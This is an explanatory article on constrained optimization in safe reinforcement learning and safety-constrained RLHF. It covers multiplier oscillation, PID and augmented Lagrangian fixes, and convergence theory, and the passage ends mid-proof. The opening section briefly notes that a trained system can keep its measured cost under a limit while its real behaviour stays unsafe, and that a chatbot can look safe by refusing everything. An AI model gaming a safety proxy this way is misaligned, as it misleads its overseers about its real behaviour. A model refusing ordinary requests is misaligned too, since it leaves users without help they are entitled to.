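# Why penalty-based safety training oscillates and what constrained optimization theory suggests

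## Training under a safety limit: the problem and the vocabulary

Safe reinforcement learning trains a system to do a task well while keeping some measure of harm within a limit. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a score, and shifts towards behaviour that scores higher. Safe reinforcement learning uses two scores. The reward measures success at the task, such as a robot's progress towards a goal or the helpfulness of a chatbot's answer. The cost measures unsafe behaviour, such as collisions or harmful advice. The developer looks for the highest reward among systems whose expected cost is at or below a chosen cost limit.

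The two scores often conflict. A robot reaches its goal sooner by cutting close to obstacles. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) note in *Safe RLHF* that a chatbot can be safe but unhelpful if it simply refuses to answer. A common remedy is to subtract some multiple of the cost from the reward and train on the difference, which raises the problem of choosing the multiple. No choice of multiple can fix a cost that measures safety poorly, because a system can then keep the measured cost under the limit while its real behaviour stays unsafe. Whether the cost captures safety is therefore a separate question from whether the optimization keeps it under the limit.

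### The constrained problem

The standard mathematical model is the constrained Markov decision process. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a distribution over starting states. A reward function r and a cost function c each assign a number to every step. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later steps count for less.

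A policy π is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps each state to a distribution over actions. Its expected reward J_R(π) is the average over many runs of the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and its expected cost J_C(π) is the same sum with c in place of r. With d for the cost limit, the problem is

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

When there are several kinds of harm, each has its own cost function and limit. A policy is feasible if its cost is at or below the limit, and strictly feasible if its cost is below the limit. The policy's margin is d − J_C(π), the limit minus its cost. The constraint is active if the best feasible policy has zero margin. This is usually the case when safety and performance conflict, and *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it as the reason to train towards the limit rather than only stay within it.

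### Language models as a special case

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard method for turning a pretrained language model into an assistant. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers use their choices to train a reward model that scores responses. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher.

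This fits the framework above with some simplifications, which Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists. The prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. The response does not determine the next prompt, so each episode ends after one step and needs no discounting. J_R becomes the average reward-model score over prompts and sampled responses.

Developers also add a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses, where x is the prompt and y the response. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model would rarely give. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT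 paper, uses the penalty to limit over-optimization of the reward model, since a learned score is reliable only on text similar to what it was fitted on. The penalty pulls the policy towards the reference model, including any unsafe behaviour that model has, so it is not itself a safety constraint.

For safety, a second learned score has to supply the cost. In Safe RLHF, the best-known application of constrained training to language models, Dai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The workers labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. From these judgments the researchers trained a cost model, which gives positive scores to harmful responses and negative scores to harmless ones. With a KL penalty of weight β, the training problem reads

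maximize E[R(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d,

where R is the reward model, C the cost model and E the average over prompts and responses.

Dai and colleagues first required every response to score at or below zero, but settled for a limit on the average because reinforcement learning has no easy way to guarantee the stricter condition. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also enforces its limit only in expectation, on the grounds that a worst-case condition makes optimization brittle. A limit on the average can still allow harmful responses. If nine responses have a cost of −3 and one has a cost of +5, the average is −2.2, which satisfies a limit of zero even though one response in ten is harmful.

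### The multiplier as a price

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes a single score, so it cannot take a limit as it stands. The Lagrangian folds the limit into the score:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The multiplier is λ. When λ is fixed, λd is constant, so maximizing L is ordinary reinforcement learning with reward r − λc.

As a simple example, suppose a policy has one setting x, such as how aggressively a robot drives. The reward is x − 0.05x², the cost is x, and the limit on the cost is 1. Without the limit, the best setting is x = 10, where the slope of the reward, 1 − 0.1x, is zero. With the limit, the best setting is x = 1. The Lagrangian is x − 0.05x² − λ(x − 1), which for a given λ peaks at x = 10(1 − λ). The correct multiplier is λ = 0.9, because it puts the peak at x = 1.

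| Multiplier λ | Best setting x (equal to the cost) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Small errors in the weight have large effects here. At a weight of 0.8, the cost is twice the limit, and at 0.95, the policy loses almost half of the reward it could have earned. In a real task, nobody knows the formula that connects weight and cost. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues warn in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) that tuning such weights by hand can be as hard as the learning problem itself.

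The multiplier sets how much reward the penalty subtracts per unit of cost. At x = 1, a slightly more aggressive setting would add reward at a rate of 0.9 per unit, and a multiplier of 0.9 exactly cancels that gain. Boyd and Vandenberghe show in *Convex Optimization* that, under suitable conditions, the correct multiplier equals the rate at which the best attainable reward rises as the limit loosens. In the example, moving the limit from 1 to 1.1 raises the best reward from 0.95 to about 1.04, close to the predicted gain of 0.09. Spoor and colleagues plot the same relation for simulated robots as a curve of best return against cost. Where the curve is steep, tightening the limit greatly reduces return.

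When a limit does not bind, its multiplier λ is zero. If the limit in the example were 12, the setting x = 10 would satisfy it with margin left, and any positive λ would only reduce reward. This is complementary slackness. At the optimum, λ(J_C − d) = 0, so λ can be positive only when the policy is exactly at the limit.

For the right penalty weight λ to exist, some policy usually has to be strictly feasible, meaning that its cost is below the limit. This requirement is called Slater's condition. If the reward is x, the cost is x² and the limit is 0, then only x = 0 is feasible, and its cost equals the limit. The penalized score x − λx² peaks at x = 1/(2λ), which shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero, so no finite λ is high enough. In practice the condition is often easy to meet. A chatbot that refuses every request is useless, but its cost will normally be well below the limit.

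### What the zero duality gap guarantees

Let g(λ) be the largest value of the Lagrangian over all policies for a given multiplier λ ≥ 0. A feasible policy has J_C − d ≤ 0, so the penalty term never lowers its Lagrangian below its reward. Each g(λ) is therefore an upper bound on the reward of any feasible policy, and the dual problem is to find the λ that gives the lowest bound. In the example, g(λ) = 5(1 − λ)² + λ. At λ = 0.9 it reaches its minimum of 0.95, which equals the reward of the constrained optimum.

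The duality gap is the difference between the lowest bound and the best feasible reward. When the gap is zero and both optima exist, the best policy and the correct multiplier form a saddle point of the Lagrangian, meaning that no other policy raises L while the multiplier is fixed, and no other multiplier lowers L while the policy is fixed. Primal-dual training searches for this point by updating the policy to raise L and the multiplier to lower it, either simultaneously or in alternation.

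Textbook theory guarantees a zero duality gap for convex problems that satisfy Slater's condition. Reinforcement learning is not convex in the policy, so this guarantee does not directly apply. Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is still zero if the reward and cost functions are bounded and Slater's condition holds. Their proof describes a policy by its occupation measure, the discounted share of time that it spends in each state taking each action. Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in these shares. The set of achievable shares is also convex, because a single policy can produce any blend of two policies' shares. The problem is therefore a linear program in the shares, and the best attainable reward is a concave function of the limit. This concavity and Slater's condition together imply that the gap is zero.

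They also studied policies with a finite number of parameters. If a neural network can approximate any policy to within error ε, the resulting loss is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ). A flexible network therefore loses little in principle, although the bound loosens as γ approaches 1 and the distant future counts for more.

A zero duality gap does not guarantee that gradient training finds the solution. The convergence theorem in the same paper assumes that, for every multiplier, the learning algorithm comes within a fixed distance of the best possible policy. Paternain and colleagues tested a small grid world with a short route over an unsafe bridge and a detour over a safe one. When they solved the policy step exactly, with a shortest-path algorithm, the gap effectively vanished. When they took a single gradient step instead, the gap shrank more slowly and only came close to zero. They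 add that most networks in use output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution, so they cannot approximate every policy. The gap can also be positive when the constraint has to hold under uncertain dynamics. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs such a case.

Even knowing the correct multiplier isn't always enough to find a policy that satisfies the constraints. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that moves between a base and two sites. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. From the base it must move to one of the sites, and from a site it may stay or return. Tossing a fair coin at every choice solves the problem. The constraints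 here are minimum amounts, so the multipliers act as bonuses for time at the sites. If both bonuses are below 1, the best response is to return to the base at every opportunity, which leaves too little time for the sites. If one bonus is above 1 and higher than the other, the best response is to stay at that site forever. The correct value for both is exactly 1, but then every policy earns the same score, so the multipliers don't determine which policy to use.

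The underlying reason is that the best policy under a constraint may need to randomize, while a policy can always maximize an ordinary reward without randomizing. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows that randomizing over at most one extra action per constraint can be enough. But even this much randomization creates ties between actions, and the multiplier cannot determine how often the policy should choose each tied action.

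In RLHF the KL penalty removes these ties, at least on paper. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, give the best policy for a fixed multiplier in closed form. In the notation used here,

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp((R(x, y) − λC(x, y))/β).

Each multiplier now determines one policy, which is the reference model reweighted towards responses with high reward and low cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses the formula to search over a single number, the multiplier, instead of over policies.

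However, the formula covers every possible distribution of responses, whereas training adjusts the parameters of a particular network, and the objective is not concave in those parameters. Li and colleagues also point out that standard primal-dual guarantees apply to an average over the policies produced during training, but developers deploy the last iterate, the final policy. According to *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, averaging the parameters of a large model does not solve this problem.

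### Four ways to impose the limit, and when it has to hold

Developers have four main ways of building a cost limit into training:

- A fixed penalty keeps the weight on cost at a value chosen before training starts.
- A learned multiplier follows the measured cost, with the update λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is a step size.
- A barrier adds a term such as μ·log(d − J_C), with a small positive μ, so that the objective falls without bound as the margin vanishes. Boyd and Vandenberghe date the early interior-point methods, from which the idea comes, to the 1960s.
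- A projection method alters each policy update so that, to first order, the step does not break the limit.

Learning the multiplier removes the need to guess λ, but it still requires choosing a starting value and step size. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for a safe reinforcement learning library, warns that setting either one too large can reduce the reward, and setting either one too small can let the policy violate the limit.

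The choice of approach depends partly on when the limit has to hold. No user acts on the responses a chatbot produces while training on stored prompts, so the policy the developer releases matters most. A physical robot that learns by driving around people can injure someone on its first day, and a software agent that trains with access to live systems can do damage long before release. The robot and the agent need safety throughout training, meaning that every intermediate policy has to be feasible. A learned multiplier does not ensure this, because it reacts to violations after they occur. A barrier is designed to keep every policy feasible, but it needs a strictly feasible policy to start from because the logarithm is undefined at or beyond the limit. Requiring safety only at the end of training is a weaker demand, but a run whose cost oscillates around the limit can still fail it if training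 stops while the cost is above the limit.

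## Theory: why a penalty adjusted by feedback oscillates

A learned multiplier adds up past violations, so it keeps rising while the cost is above its limit, even after the cost has started to fall. This delay can make the cost oscillate around the limit even when every measurement is exact.

### Training as a damped oscillator

Platt and Barr (1988), in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, worked out the mathematics for the neural networks of their day. They minimize a function f(x) subject to g(x) = 0. In safe reinforcement learning, x holds the policy's parameters, f is the reward with its sign reversed, and g is the cost minus the limit, J_C − d. The condition g = 0 describes an active constraint. Treating training as continuous in time, with a dot for the rate of change, the policy descends the penalized objective while the multiplier adds up violations:

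ẋ = −∇f − λ∇g

λ̇ = αg

The constant α sets how fast the multiplier changes relative to the policy. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel added it to the original equations in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020).

To find the motion of the policy alone, differentiate the first equation with respect to time. By the chain rule, ∇f changes at the rate ∇²f ẋ, where ∇²f is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The term λ∇g changes for two reasons, because the policy moves and because the multiplier does. This gives

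ẍ = −(∇²f + λ∇²g)ẋ − λ̇∇g.

Substituting αg for λ̇ and writing A for the matrix in brackets gives

ẍ + Aẋ + αg∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

This is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction. The last term is the spring, which pulls the policy towards the surface where the cost equals the limit, and a larger α makes it stiffer. The middle term is the friction, which comes from the curvature of the penalized objective. The multiplier adds inertia by storing past violations, whereas plain gradient descent has none because its velocity depends only on the current gradient.

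Platt and Barr used an energy argument to find when the swings die out. In the notation above, the energy is ½|ẋ|² + ½αg², where the first term is kinetic and the second is stored in the spring. By the equation of motion, its time derivative is −ẋᵀAẋ. If A is positive definite, so that friction opposes motion in every direction, the energy falls whenever the policy is moving. As long as the variables stay bounded, the policy comes to rest at a candidate solution of the constrained problem.

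A is always positive definite when f is a strictly convex quadratic function and g is linear. A neural network's reward is not such a simple function of its parameters, so damping can be zero or negative in some directions, and oscillations in those directions can persist or grow. Platt and Barr encountered this problem when using their method to recover a permutation matrix from a noisy signal. Their linear objective provided no damping of its own, and the basic method produced undamped oscillations.

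### One run in numbers

The driving example from the previous section has reward x − 0.05x², cost x and a limit of 1. The correct multiplier is 0.9. Its equations are ẋ = 1 − 0.1x − λ and λ̇ = α(x − 1), which combine into

ẍ + 0.1ẋ + α(x − 1) = 0.

How much the system oscillates depends on the damping ratio, which is the friction divided by 2√α. At a ratio of 1 or more, the cost settles without oscillating. Here the friction is 0.1 and α = 0.04, so the ratio is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The cost swings from one side of the limit to the other, and each swing is about 44% as large as the one before it. These figures don't include the effect of the floor at λ = 0, which the run below never reaches.

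Suppose training starts at the limit with a multiplier of 0.5, which is too low. The cost rises and peaks at 2.42 at time 6.8. The multiplier has reached only 0.76 by then, and it keeps rising because the cost is still above the limit. It peaks at 1.08 at time 16.2, when the cost returns to the limit of 1. The penalty is now too strong, so the cost falls to 0.37, where the reward is 0.36 instead of the attainable 0.95. The cost then peaks again at 1.28.

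Without friction, the multiplier would peak exactly a quarter of a cycle after the cost. In this run, friction makes the delay slightly longer. Stooke and colleagues found the same quarter-cycle (90-degree) lag in their training curves and described it as typical of a badly tuned integral controller, which sets its output from the accumulated error.

Updating the multiplier faster helps in one respect, but it is not a full cure. The table compares four runs that all start from a cost of 1 and a multiplier of 0.5. The last run includes a proportional term β, which the next subsection explains.

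| Multiplier rate α | Proportional term β | First peak in cost | Size of each swing relative to the last | Decay rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0 | 3.94 | no swings | 0.05 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 2.42 | 44% | 0.05 |
| 0.16 | 0 | 1.83 | 67% | 0.05 |
| 0.04 | 0.3 | 1.74 | no swings | 0.2 |

Raising α from 0.04 to 0.16 halves the length of a cycle, from 32 to 16 units of time, and lowers the first peak. But the swings take as long as before to die out. Their size shrinks in proportion to e^(−0.05t) in both runs, because the decay rate is half the friction and α does not affect the friction. A tenfold reduction takes about 46 units of time either way, so the run with the larger α goes through more swings in that time.

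### Adding proportional and derivative terms

The friction can also come from the multiplier. Stooke and colleagues let it respond to the current violation as well as the accumulated one, so that λ̇ = αg + βġ. Repeating the derivation gives

ẍ + (A + β∇g∇gᵀ)ẋ + αg∇g = 0.

The new matrix β∇g∇gᵀ is never negative in any direction and adds friction along the cost gradient. In the driving example, friction rises from 0.1 to 0.1 + β. With α = 0.04, a proportional term of β = 0.3 raises it to 0.4, the critical value 2√α. The cost then peaks at 1.74 and returns to the limit without undershooting, and its deviation from the limit decays four times as fast. Raising β above 0.3 only slows the return.

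The full method borrows the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller from engineering. After each batch of experience it computes the violation Δ = J_C − d and updates

I ← max(0, I + Δ)

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·max(0, J_C − J_C,prev)),

where J_C,prev is the previous cost and the three constants K are settings. With K_P = K_D = 0, this is an ordinary learned multiplier.

The integral term K_I·I removes any lasting violation. A proportional term alone cannot, because it produces a penalty only while the cost is above the limit. In the driving example, the rule λ = 0.3(x − 1) settles where 1 − 0.1x = 0.3(x − 1), which gives a cost of 3.25, still above the limit of 1. The integral can stay at 0.9 after the violation has gone.

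The proportional term damps the oscillation. It raises the penalty as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and shrinks as the cost falls back toward the limit, so the accumulated part of the penalty has less time to overshoot.

The derivative term responds to a rising cost even before it reaches the limit. Its effect on the dynamics is less simple. In the driving example, a derivative term of strength γ that acted on both rises and falls would turn the equation into

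(1 + γ)ẍ + 0.1ẋ + α(x − 1) = 0.

The derivative term makes the policy behave as if it were heavier. The policy approaches the limit more slowly, but the damping ratio falls, so the derivative term complements the proportional term and cannot replace it. Stooke and colleagues make the derivative term respond only to increases in cost, so that it does not resist decreases, and they warn that derivative control can be unstable.

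Their method also divides the policy's objective by 1 + λ, because a large multiplier would otherwise cause very large parameter updates. The right constants still depend on units. If a developer multiplies all rewards by ten, the correct multiplier rises tenfold, and so must all three constants. Stooke and colleagues reduce this dependence by rescaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. They tuned the constants by hand and found that the proportional term damped the swings in experiments with simulated robots over a wide range of K_I. In *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, however, Dai, Ji and colleagues consider the method hard to apply because it is sensitive to the three constants.

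Standard momentum speeds up ordinary training by carrying part of each update into the next. Applied to the multiplier, it tends to worsen the oscillation, because it keeps raising the multiplier after the violation has ended. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez et al., 2024) proves that two common forms of momentum are special cases of a proportional-integral controller with a smoothed error signal. The controller can therefore reproduce both forms, and it has other settings that damp the oscillation.

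Sohrabi and colleagues also examine a simpler fix, which resets the multiplier to zero as soon as the policy is strictly feasible. This stops the accumulated penalty from pushing the cost far below the limit. But a noisy cost estimate can make a policy at the limit look strictly feasible, and the reset then removes a penalty that the policy still needs.

### The case without friction

Without any curvature, the swings do not die out. In the standard example, one player chooses x to minimize the product xy and another chooses y to maximize it. The saddle point is at x = y = 0, and in continuous time the two variables circle it forever at a constant distance.

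Training in discrete steps makes this worse. Li and colleagues analyse the general bilinear problem, in which the objective is linear in each player's variables when the other's are fixed. One simultaneous gradient step multiplies the variables by a matrix with eigenvalues 1 ± iασ, where α is the step size and σ is a singular value of the matrix that couples the two players. Each eigenvalue has magnitude √(1 + α²σ²), which is always greater than 1, so the variables spiral outward. With ασ = 0.1, a full turn takes about 63 steps and widens the spiral by 37%. With a smaller step size, the variables still spiral outward, but more slowly.

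This case matters for safe reinforcement learning because the Lagrangian is bilinear in the policy's occupancy measure and the multiplier. A KL penalty adds curvature with respect to the policy, and representing the policy with a neural network changes the curvature again, sometimes unfavourably.

The order of the updates also matters. Sohrabi and colleagues recommend updating the multiplier first and then the policy with the new multiplier, since earlier work showed that alternating updates stay bounded on bilinear problems where simultaneous ones diverge. In the driving example, with policy steps of size 1, simultaneous updates converge only if α is below 0.1, while alternating updates shrink the swings by about 5% per step at both α = 0.04 and α = 0.16. Alternating adds almost no computation, because the training code can reuse the same reward and cost measurements. On the bilinear problem,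 however, it only stops the variables from spiraling outward, and they keep circling.

### Why a good average is not enough

The average position of a circling point is close to the centre of the circle. If the step size is proportional to 1/√T for a run of T steps, the bilinear spiral widens by at most a constant factor, and the average of all T positions comes within a distance of order 1/√T of the saddle point. Many convergence theorems for constrained reinforcement learning likewise apply to the average over training. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) calls this average-iterate convergence and distinguishes it from last-iterate convergence, in which the final policy and multiplier approach a saddle point.

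Developers can learn little about any single policy from guarantees about averages. Ding, Wei and colleagues point out in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* that averages hide oscillation, because unused margin at one step can offset a violation at another. A run whose cost alternates between 0 and 2 meets a limit of 1 on average, yet half of its policies have twice the permitted cost. Averaging learning curves over several runs also hides the oscillation, because the runs do not rise and fall at the same time.

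A developer could deploy the average literally by storing every policy from training and drawing one at random for each episode or conversation. The expected cost would be right, but some users would get a policy far over the limit. Storing many copies of a large model is also expensive.

Averaging a network's parameters is no substitute for averaging its behaviour, because the behaviour is not linear in the parameters. Moskovitz and colleagues demonstrate this on a two-state problem where the agent earns reward for an action it may take at most half the time. Averaging converged for a policy stored in a table but failed for one represented by a network.

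### A policy that jumps between two extremes

Oscillation can also occur when the policy responds to the multiplier immediately. Suppose policy A has reward 10 and cost 3, policy B has reward 4 and cost 0, and the cost limit is 1. The best feasible choice is a mixture that uses A one third of the time, which has an average cost of exactly 1 and an average reward of 6.

With multiplier λ, the penalized score is 10 − 3λ for A and 4 for B, so the two tie at λ = 2. Below 2, the best response is always A, which violates the limit, and above 2 it is always B, which gives up reward unnecessarily. At exactly 2, every mixture of A and B ties, as the policies did in the earlier example of the agent visiting two sites.

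Now suppose the multiplier starts at 1.95 and changes after each round of training by 0.1 times the violation. Training picks A, and the multiplier rises by 0.1 × (3 − 1) to 2.15. Training then picks B twice, and the multiplier falls by 0.1 each time, back to 1.95. The cycle then repeats, with costs of 3, 0, 0 that average exactly 1. The average reward is 6, which is the best attainable. But each individual policy is either unsafe (A) or needlessly weak (B).

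A smaller step narrows the range of the multiplier, but the jump between A and B stays the same size. A PID rule does not help either, because an exact best response to any multiplier is all A or all B, except at the tie.

A KL penalty smooths the jump. Let its strength be β, now the KL weight and not the proportional term, and let the reference policy choose A and B equally often. The best response then uses A with probability

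p(λ) = 1/(1 + exp(−(6 − 3λ)/β)).

This equals one third at λ* = 2 + (β ln 2)/3, so a single multiplier now gives the right mixture. Whether training reaches λ* depends on the multiplier's step size η. The update is λ ← λ + η(3p(λ) − 1), which multiplies a small error near λ* by about 1 − 2η/β. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires η < β. With β = 0.1, a step size of 0.05 removes almost all of a small error in one update. A step size of 0.2 multiplies the error by about −3, so the policy again jumps from one side of the right mixture to the other.

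The same calculation applies to any set of responses to a prompt. Under an exact KL-regularized best response, the average cost falls by Var(C)/β per unit of multiplier, where Var(C) is the variance of the cost under the policy. The multiplier's step size must therefore be below 2β/Var(C) for the updates to converge near the solution. In the example, the variance is 2, so the limit is β, as found above. The step must be smaller when the KL penalty is weak or the cost varies widely between responses.

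In practice, training takes a few gradient steps between multiplier updates instead of computing an exact best response. This makes the jumps less abrupt but brings back the lag described earlier. Li and colleagues classify existing methods for language models by how fully they solve the policy step, from a few gradient steps to the exact formula. Solving it more fully reduces the interference between the two updates but takes more compute.

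### A slower multiplier

Many convergence proofs assume separated time scales, meaning that the multiplier changes much more slowly than the policy. The oscillator equation shows why this can work. In the driving example, the swings disappear when α is 0.0025 or less, because the friction term is then large enough relative to the spring term.

The drawback is that the cost stays above the limit for a long time. In the run with α = 0.0025, it reaches almost four times the limit and then approaches it only gradually from above. Stooke and colleagues also object that slow multipliers can allow many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect. Ding and colleagues add that methods with two time scales are hard to tune, and that a proof of eventual convergence does not limit oscillation within a finite run.

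A slow multiplier also gives the policy time to reach its best response, which in the example with policies A and B jumps between the two. Separating the time scales therefore works best when the best response changes smoothly with the multiplier, for instance under a strong enough KL penalty.

### The augmented Lagrangian

The augmented Lagrangian keeps the learned multiplier and subtracts ½cg² from the reward objective. For a constraint that must hold exactly, the effective weight on cost becomes λ + cg, so it rises immediately when the cost does. Platt and Barr used the quadratic term to stop the undamped oscillation in their decoding problem, where any c from 0.02 to 2 was enough.

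In the driving example, the term raises the friction from 0.1 to 0.1 + c, just as a proportional term does. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, prove that this is no coincidence. They write proportional-integral control as

λ ← max(0, λ + ηg + ω(g − g_prev)),

where g_prev is the previous violation. For equality constraints, this rule produces exactly the same sequence of policies as gradient training on the augmented Lagrangian if ω = c and the starting values match. For inequality constraints the two sequences can differ, because the floor at zero enters the calculations at different points. Both methods still have the same stable solutions, provided that every active constraint has a positive multiplier.

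Because of this equivalence, some older theory also applies to PI control. Near a well-behaved solution, a large enough ω removes the oscillation. If ω is too large, however, the problem becomes ill-conditioned, meaning that the objective is much steeper in some directions than in others. Training then has to take small steps to stay stable in the steep directions, so it makes slow progress in the rest. The right ω depends on the curvature at the solution, which developers don't know in advance, so they still have to tune ω.

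The augmented term also resolves the tie between policies A and B. At λ = 2, every mixture would otherwise have the same score, but the term subtracts ½c(3p − 1)², so p = 1/3 is the only maximum. This works because the term depends on the square of the average cost, which a fixed weight on each step's cost cannot reproduce.

Dai, Ji and colleagues use the same construction for deep reinforcement learning. They prove that a finite penalty weight c is enough for the augmented problem to have the same feasible optimal solutions as the original, whereas a quadratic penalty without a multiplier would need an infinite weight. Near the solution, the remaining violation is roughly (λ* − λ)/c, so a larger c reduces the violation caused by an inaccurate multiplier. Their algorithm increases c whenever the violation stays too large. They do not prove that gradient training of a network finds these solutions.

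Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien show that the augmented Lagrangian is equivalent to PI control only when the policy takes one gradient step per multiplier update. From the second step onward, PI control trains the policy against a fixed multiplier, while the augmented Lagrangian keeps adjusting its effective weight. Stooke and colleagues took several policy steps per update in their experiments, so the equivalence does not fully explain their results. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend using the augmented Lagrangian explicitly in such cases.

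### Regularizing the policy and the multiplier

Another way to add friction is to change the problem slightly so that it curves in both variables. Ding and colleagues add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices random, and a quadratic penalty on the multiplier, both with weight τ. The entropy bonus smooths the policy's response as the KL penalty does. The quadratic penalty makes the multiplier lose a small fraction of its value at every update.

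The leak biases the result. In the driving example, let the multiplier follow λ̇ = 0.04(x − 1) − κλ. The friction rises to 0.1 + κ, but the policy no longer settles at the limit, because only a permanent violation can offset the leak. With κ = 0.01, the cost settles at about 1.22. With κ = 0.3, which would match the critical damping of the proportional term, it would settle at 4.86. Ding and colleagues keep the bias small by choosing a small τ, and show that training against a slightly stricter limit can remove the remaining violation.

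Their theorem covers the last iterate and lets the policy and multiplier move on the same time scale. The number of updates needed to bring the final policy within ε of the best reward and the limit grows roughly as 1/ε⁶, so halving the error takes about 64 times as many updates. The proof assumes that a strictly feasible policy exists and that reward and cost values are exact. A second version allows policies whose scores for each action are linear in fixed features. Its bound includes estimation errors divided by τ, and the guarantee requires these errors to be of order ε⁸.

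### Optimistic updates

Optimistic methods correct each step with a guess about the next gradient. The simplest version replaces the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. On the bilinear problem, this turns each step slightly inward. With ασ = 0.1, ordinary updates widen the spiral by about 0.5% per step, and optimistic updates for both players shrink it by about the same amount.

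ReLOAD applies the correction to both the policy and the multiplier. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that the last iterate converges when the algorithm works directly with occupancy measures, which make the problem convex. The method can find a randomized optimum despite the ties. In the example with A and B, a multiplier of 2 stays constant only under the mixture with one third A. Optimistic training approaches that mixture and that multiplier together.

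Moskovitz and colleagues also prove that correcting only one of the two is not enough in general. This seems to conflict with the result of Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, whose method corrects only the multiplier, but the two methods update differently. ReLOAD's analysis ties the size of the correction to the step size. On the product xy with simultaneous updates, a correction of that size to one player almost exactly offsets the outward drift, so the variables keep circling. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien update the multiplier first and allow a larger correction, which damps the oscillation.

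Ding and colleagues prove a much faster rate for their optimistic method. Its error falls by at least a constant factor at each update. The theorem assumes that all optimal policies visit any given state equally often and that an episode can start in any state. The factor depends on the problem, and nobody can normally compute it in advance. For a large problem, it may be so close to 1 that progress is slow.

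Li and colleagues extend the approach to language models with a KL penalty. At each iteration, their algorithm predicts the next policy and multiplier, then uses the predictions to update both. If the algorithm can choose any distribution of responses, the last iterate converges similarly fast. The proof assumes a strictly feasible policy, bounded scores and a reference model that gives every response a probability of at least some p_min > 0.

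A small problem with two possible responses illustrates the theorem. The constraint allows the more rewarding response at most 30% of the time, which is exactly how often the reference model produces it. The best policy is therefore the reference model, with a multiplier of 1. Ordinary primal-dual training kept oscillating around this solution, while the optimistic method converged to it.

### What remains open for neural networks

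For policies with parameters, Li and colleagues guarantee only that the last iterate reaches a neighbourhood of the solution. The size of the neighbourhood depends on the error of each update and on p_min, which is extremely small for long responses. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^940 possible responses of 200 tokens, so at least one has a probability of about 10^−940 or less. The proof also assumes updates that account for how each parameter changes the whole distribution of responses. In their language-model experiments, they used ordinary clipped policy updates and corrected only the multiplier, so the theorem does not directly cover the system they tested.

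ReLOAD has a similar gap. Its proof covers occupancy measures, but its practical version trains networks, a non-convex case whose theory Moskovitz and colleagues leave open. The practical version also has to keep a copy of the previous value network, which estimates future reward and cost. It needs the copy because the previous gradient came from different samples, so subtracting that gradient directly would mix a change in the policy with a change in the data.

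Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien's results apply to non-convex problems, but only near a solution. They do not show that training gets close enough to one for the damping to take effect, and a local solution can still have a much lower reward than the best feasible policy. For inequality constraints, which include nearly all safety limits, global convergence has not been proven even when the problem is convex.

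## Theory: why training settles at the limit and jitters there

The swings described so far come from a multiplier that reacts late. Training with a fixed penalty has no such delay, but its cost often crosses back and forth over the limit too. This happens because the best policy usually lies exactly at the limit, where many penalty rules change abruptly.

### Why the best policy uses the whole cost budget

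*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves a boundary optimality theorem for problems with finitely many states and actions. Suppose some policy is feasible, but every policy with the highest possible reward breaks the limit. Then every constrained optimum has a cost of exactly d.

The proof is by contradiction. Let π* be a constrained optimum with margin left, so that J_C(π*) < d, and let π_r be a policy that maximizes reward when there is no limit. By assumption, π_r costs more than d. It must also earn more than π*, because otherwise π* would be a feasible policy with the highest possible reward. Now blend the occupancy measures of the two policies, with share p for π_r and 1 − p for π*. Reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, so the blend has

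J_R = (1 − p)J_R(π*) + pJ_R(π_r)

J_C = (1 − p)J_C(π*) + pJ_C(π_r).

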